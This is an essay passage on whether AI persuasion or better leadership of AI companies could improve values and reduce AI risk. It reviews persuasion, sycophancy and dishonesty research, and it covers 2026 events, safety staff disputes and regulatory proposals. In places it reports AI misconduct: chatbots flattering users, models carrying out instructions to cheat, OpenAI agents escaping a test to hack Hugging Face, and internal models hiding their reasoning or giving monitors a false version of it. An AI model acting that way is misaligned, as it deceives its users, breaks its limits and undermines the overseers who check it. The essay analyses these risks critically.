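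The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question measure detected an effect of covert persuasion, but it was only a tenth as large as that of the open conversation. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately.

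Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. The mentions were also too short to persuade many of those who saw them. A chatbot instructed to encourage kindness or concern for future generations would probably have the same difficulty, since most people use a chatbot to get something done.

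Open persuasion needs people who are willing to listen. Suppose that a conversation shifts opinion by 21 points and that a seventh of the effect remains after several months. If one adult in ten agrees to take part, national opinion moves by

21 × (1/7) × 0.1 = 0.3 points

This is roughly the change that cohort replacement produced in one year in the earlier example. AI could repeat the conversation at little cost, but people might not keep returning, and it is unclear whether the effects would add up.

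### From opinions to conduct

Most of these studies measured what people said they believed. The original conspiracy experiments also asked about behaviour, but only intended behaviour.

Hackenburg's team did measure behavior in one experiment. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. But when the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on their giving.

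Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

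The conversations that changed attitudes most were no better than the others at getting people to sign. The first experiment compared only 15 versions of the conversation, so it could have missed a moderate link, but the second found no clear link either. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who already did.

If this pattern holds more widely, AI is better at getting people to act on their values than at giving them new ones. That could help a campaign for an AI treaty that already has many passive supporters. It is less promising for a plan that requires real sacrifices, because giving a signature takes only a minute and an email address.

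### How AI could make people worse

Many people ask chatbots for advice about quarrels with friends, partners and colleagues. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer on 51% of the online forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

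The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering one were more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, willingness was 21% and 28% lower. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce the effect.

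The experiments measured only intentions, and nobody checked who later apologised. They also compared two kinds of AI reply with each other, not with getting no advice, so flattery may have made people worse or criticism may have made them better. If criticism helped, an honest chatbot could be good for its users. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which a developer could try to correct.

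Developers may have little reason to do so, because participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the basic income experiment, people whose chatbot was quietly arguing with them became less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that built a morally demanding chatbot might lose customers to a company whose chatbot told them they were right.

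Delegating tasks to AI can also make cheating easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people a few cents for each die roll they reported, and more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% were honest when they delegated the reporting to AI by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

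The dial probably exaggerates the difference, because six of its seven settings counted as dishonest. But honesty also fell, to about 75%, when people had to write an exact rule for the machine. This seems to have happened because delegation made it easier to profit from a lie without feeling dishonest, not because people became worse within a few minutes.

The researchers also compared how people and AI models responded to written instructions. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on cheating to the end of each instruction made the models comply much less often, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often.

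This is small-scale evidence that obedient machines could help a would-be dictator. If AI assistants replace people who sometimes refuse, conduct can get worse even if everyone's values stay the same.

### Whose values would AI spread?

Chatbots can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model instructed to promote a theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points. Debunking had a small advantage, since 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But that advantage comes from factual evidence. There may be no similar advantage when two groups disagree about what matters, and both kinds of ethics spread in Lyu's experiment.

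Rival campaigns that used AI to spread opposing values might cancel each other out, as Christiano feared, but the side with more money or a more popular chatbot would have an advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could buy the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That attempt was too crude to go unnoticed, but it showed that a company that controls a popular chatbot can change overnight what the chatbot tells people.

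Cheap persuasion could instead help small charities compete with rich opponents. Covert persuasion may also be easy to expose, because it has to show up in what the chatbot says. Velez and colleagues suggest having independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers.

Even if the values were good, a company or government might have no right to use AI to spread them. An open campaign that people can ignore is no worse than a poster against drunk driving, but a covert one doesn't give people the chance to consider the argument and reject it. A government that uses AI to change its citizens' values also changes the voters who judge it, so winning the next election wouldn't show that they had freely approved of what it did.

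Like biomedical enhancement, such a programme could also help whoever ran it seize power. Mediation is easier to defend because the participants supply the opinions and can reject the result. They would still need to trust that the AI was not favouring one side.

### Would the help arrive in time?

AI that could transform a population's values would probably be capable enough to be dangerous. If it had unintended goals, it might pass them on to the people it was meant to improve. Before trusting it with the task, developers would have to make sure that its own values were good, which would already deal with one of the main dangers. The AI could still help with others, such as misuse or a race between states.

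People don't have to wait for an AI that understands ethics better than they do, however. The model that reduced belief in conspiracy theories is already years out of date, and today's chatbots can out-argue champion debaters. Existing systems could help negotiators look for common ground, give honest advice about quarrels or encourage supporters of a treaty to write to their representatives.

But if existing AI is already this persuasive, its main limits are how much attention people give it and how quickly its effects fade. A more capable system would not necessarily overcome either. AI may also add little to what curious people can find for themselves. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), British participants who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. The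 best hope for the next two years is therefore that AI shifts opinion by a few points on a particular question, which could decide a close vote but would not make people much better in general.

### Could very capable AI make people wiser?

A more ambitious hope is that AI will eventually reason about ethics much better than any human. Bostrom has suggested that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. A superintelligent adviser could expose errors in people's reasoning and settle many of the factual disputes behind their moral disagreements. For instance, two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may mainly disagree about what would happen afterwards.

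Forethought's essay on convergence gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would make people's moral views converge. People may start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting on them. Some of today's moral agreement may also exist only because nobody has reflected for long, just as two people who set out from the same spot in any direction are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

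Many people may not want moral advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, rather than whether it is wrong. People could choose their AI advisers the same way. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead.

The essay also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. Such truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. Without them, people with different starting points have little reason to arrive at the same view.

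AI might instead make people more generous by making them rich, since most people only want to spend so much on themselves. What billionaires give away today provides little support for this. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year, only about 6% of what their wealth could earn.

However, people with different values can often make a bargain, so avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require convergence. In one of the essay's examples, Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. AI could help rivals find similar bargains on more important issues without changing what either side values.

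Moral advice from a superintelligent AI would come too late to help people decide whether to build the first one. It could still help prevent value lock-in, but only if whoever controlled the AI had not already made their own values permanent.

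## Is it enough to change the people who build and govern AI?

A few thousand people build and govern the most capable AI systems, and Bostrom is right that it is easier to change a small group than to change nearly everyone. But many of these people already say they fear what they are building, and they continue because of competition, money and the belief that someone worse would take their place. Changing those pressures may therefore affect their decisions more than making them better people would.

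### How the public's values reach an AI company

If a whole population became morally better, the improvement would still have to affect the people who decide how to train and release AI. Voters, customers, investors or staff could influence them, but none of these groups can do so reliably.

Voters already want safer AI. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. But public support often isn't enough to change a law. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the fate of 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States, and found that even proposals with 80% support succeeded only 43% of the time. They concluded that rich people and business groups have far more influence than average citizens. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that rich and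 middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. The main obstacle may be that any law is hard to change. The roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States have no vote on the rules for American companies.

Customers can refuse to buy a product, but they can't see how a company uses AI internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate inside both companies about keeping future models for internal use only. A boycott could still cut the revenue that pays for such a model, but customers would have to object to a model they had never seen.

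Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The company has since gone public. An investor who refuses to buy shares on moral grounds mostly leaves them for someone else to buy.

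Company leaders are closest to the decisions, but the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks even they have little freedom. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* quotes him as saying that companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because any that held back alone would disappear. This is probably too strong. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and the company survived. Company leaders can show some restraint, but how much depends partly on how far ahead their company is.

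### Keeping malevolent people out of power

One way to improve leadership is to keep the worst people out of it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) points out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Such people are also more likely to seek power. With advanced AI, one of them might do more damage than any past dictator, or rule for much longer.

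Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, so that institutions can screen candidates for powerful positions. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the idea cautiously because the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities in this field than in its top priorities.

Choosing morally better people to build and govern AI would require very few people to change jobs, and nobody's character would have to change. This could reduce the risk that someone uses AI to seize power or lock in cruel values. It would help less with a race to build AI between people of ordinary decency, and hardly at all with accidents.

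Existing tests are not good enough. Many employers give applicants "integrity tests", which ask about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking. A 2012 review by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the tests had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that people admitted to, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records. If a test of malevolence had a correlation of 0.15 with actual malevolence, and scores followed a bell curve, rejecting the worst-scoring tenth of candidates would catch about 19% of the most malevolent 1%. Rejecting a tenth at random would catch 10%. Skilled manipulators might be caught even less often than the 19% figure suggests.

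Past conduct may be a better guide than a questionnaire. Ceará screened its new patrol officers by their disciplinary records, but it also trained them and paid them more, so nobody knows how much difference the screening made.

Getting leaders to take the test is an even harder problem. The American military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons, but not the president, who can order their use. Founders run several of the largest AI companies, and no hiring committee chose them. A dictator could refuse the test or use it to discredit rivals. Screening is more practical for people who are hired or appointed, such as a new chief executive or an engineer with access to a model's code.

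### Would an ethics code help?

Professional bodies try to improve ordinary developers with codes of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of one large body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and to choose what they would do in 11 situations. A random half read a short version of the code, while the others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

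The code made no statistically significant difference to any decision in either group, but the study was small. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of two actions, compared with 59% of those who didn't see it. With only about 50 professionals on each side of that comparison, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of around 27 percentage points or more. The study therefore rules out a dramatic effect on these hypothetical decisions, but it could have missed a modest one.

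McNamara and colleagues also had a more promising result, from a scenario that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars pollute less during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, but some of the other students said they would. This is weak evidence that a concrete example may work better than a list of principles, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. In the experiments with honesty oaths, specific promises also worked better than general appeals to honesty.

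Better judgement achieves little if the people who have it can't stop a bad decision. At Volkswagen, for example, some engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

### What happened when AI staff objected

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

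Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety leader at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses humans. He thought the risk from current models was low.

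At the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack, and was told he was fired for how he had communicated with the group. Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she was fired for her access to an executive's email, which she says the company's IT staff had failed to revoke. All three believe they acted within the rules.

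OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also describes an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the company hasn't published its evidence. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking up, since employees can't see which conduct led to them.

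By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills. Some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

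Four days after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic's example and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". But the hacks alone might have led to that promise, so it is hard to say how much the resignation contributed. Both companies kept trying to build more capable systems.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in persuading employees to leave, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them.

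A company can become less cautious when employees who object to dangerous work leave. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 researchers would refuse to help release a system they considered dangerous. If half of those 300 leave and the company replaces them with people who would help, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 15%. If it takes refusals from 20% of the researchers to delay a release, too few now remain to delay it.

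That argument for staying works only if the 300 would refuse, because employees who never refuse anything do little to restrain the company by staying. But Coxon described an atmosphere of resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part safely.

Employees can have more power when they threaten to leave together than when they leave individually. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. The staff used their power to restore a chief executive rather than to slow AI development. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested on moral grounds against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The project continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge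 not to develop AI for weapons.

Former employees can also make the companies easier to check. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains that many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because they thought less careful people would take their company's place if it stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if it continued. Benton thinks independent checks could change those incentives. But evaluators like METR need people inside the companies to explain what the evaluators are looking at, as Korbak did. If every safety-minded employee took Bengio's advice, inspections would become harder.

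### Rules that work on people as they are

Enforcement can change behaviour without improving anyone. Suppose a company would gain g by secretly breaking a safety agreement. If p is the chance that inspectors catch it and F is what it would then lose, even a completely selfish company does better to comply when

pF > g

If a company would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion. Verification also reassures companies that would hold back if they were sure their rivals were doing the same.

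Goodwill lowers the penalty needed. If a company's leaders would give up an amount m to avoid breaking their word, they comply when

pF + m > g

Without enforcement, m would have to exceed $10 billion. With an expected penalty of $9 billion, m would only have to exceed $1 billion, so a modest amount of decency can be enough when there is enforcement.

Parking violations by diplomats in New York were an unusually clear test of both. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Norway's diplomats had no unpaid tickets, while Kuwait's averaged more than 200 each per year. When the city gained the power to confiscate diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. Values or habits from home made a large difference while there was no penalty, but enforcement got nearly everyone to comply within weeks.

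The penalty has to be large enough to matter and come in time. California's 2025 law on advanced AI capped fines at $1 million per violation. A year later, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, more than a million times the maximum fine. And if a violation gave a company or state overwhelming power, nobody could punish it afterwards, so inspectors would have to find the dangerous project before it succeeded.

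### The accord, the lawsuit and the compact

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose commitments include outside evaluation and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

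This happened far faster than any change in values could have, with only five months between the attack on Hugging Face and the December deadline. But the accord has no legal penalty, so F is close to zero apart from damage to a company's reputation. A purely moral commitment depends on the goodwill that rules are meant to make less necessary. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that a company under such a system shares only what it wants to. It notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

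Auditors paid by the companies they audit may also be too lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In a trial with 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors to some at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial made auditors more honest by changing who paid them and who checked their work, and governments could do the same for AI.

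But AI audits are harder because the system itself may mislead the auditor. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false version of it. An honest, well-paid auditor could still miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to detect.

Courts could restrain AI companies against their will. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings about the technology from the companies' own leaders. An injunction would be much stronger than a voluntary promise, but the case could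 take longer than the shortest AI forecasts allow. The lawsuit might also lead executives to say less in public about the risks.

Neither an American court nor the White House can bind a Chinese developer. More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, but any agreement would need inspections and penalties to get governments that don't trust each other to cooperate.

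### Who would enforce the rules?

Somebody has to want the rules, pay for the inspectors and resist pressure to ignore violations. Benton thinks engineers could build the technical means to control the pace of AI progress, but that political will and legal protection are missing. At present, companies that agreed to hold back could be breaking competition law. Legislators could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's character, but they would have to care enough to do it.

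Experiments show that letting people punish one another doesn't produce cooperation everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities around the world play the same public goods game, in which players could pay to fine one another. In Boston, players mostly fined those who gave too little, and the average contribution was 18 out of 20 tokens. In Athens, many players also fined the generous, perhaps in revenge, and the average was under 6. Punishing generous players was more common in societies that were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating, and where the rule of law was weaker.

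AI regulators could abuse their powers too. A government might use safety as a pretext to punish a company for political disloyalty, or excuse a company that helped it spy on its opponents. Independent courts and a free press make this less likely, but they also depend on people who will defend them even when doing so harms their own interests.

The number of such people can be small. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution without any change in the public's values, but officials had to agree to a trial of new audits, and researchers had to be willing to report that the old ones were mostly false. Public concern matters most when the rules become hard to keep. Five countries decided to leave the landmine treaty once they felt threatened, and an AI agreement would come under similar pressure as soon as one government believed it could get ahead by breaking the agreement.
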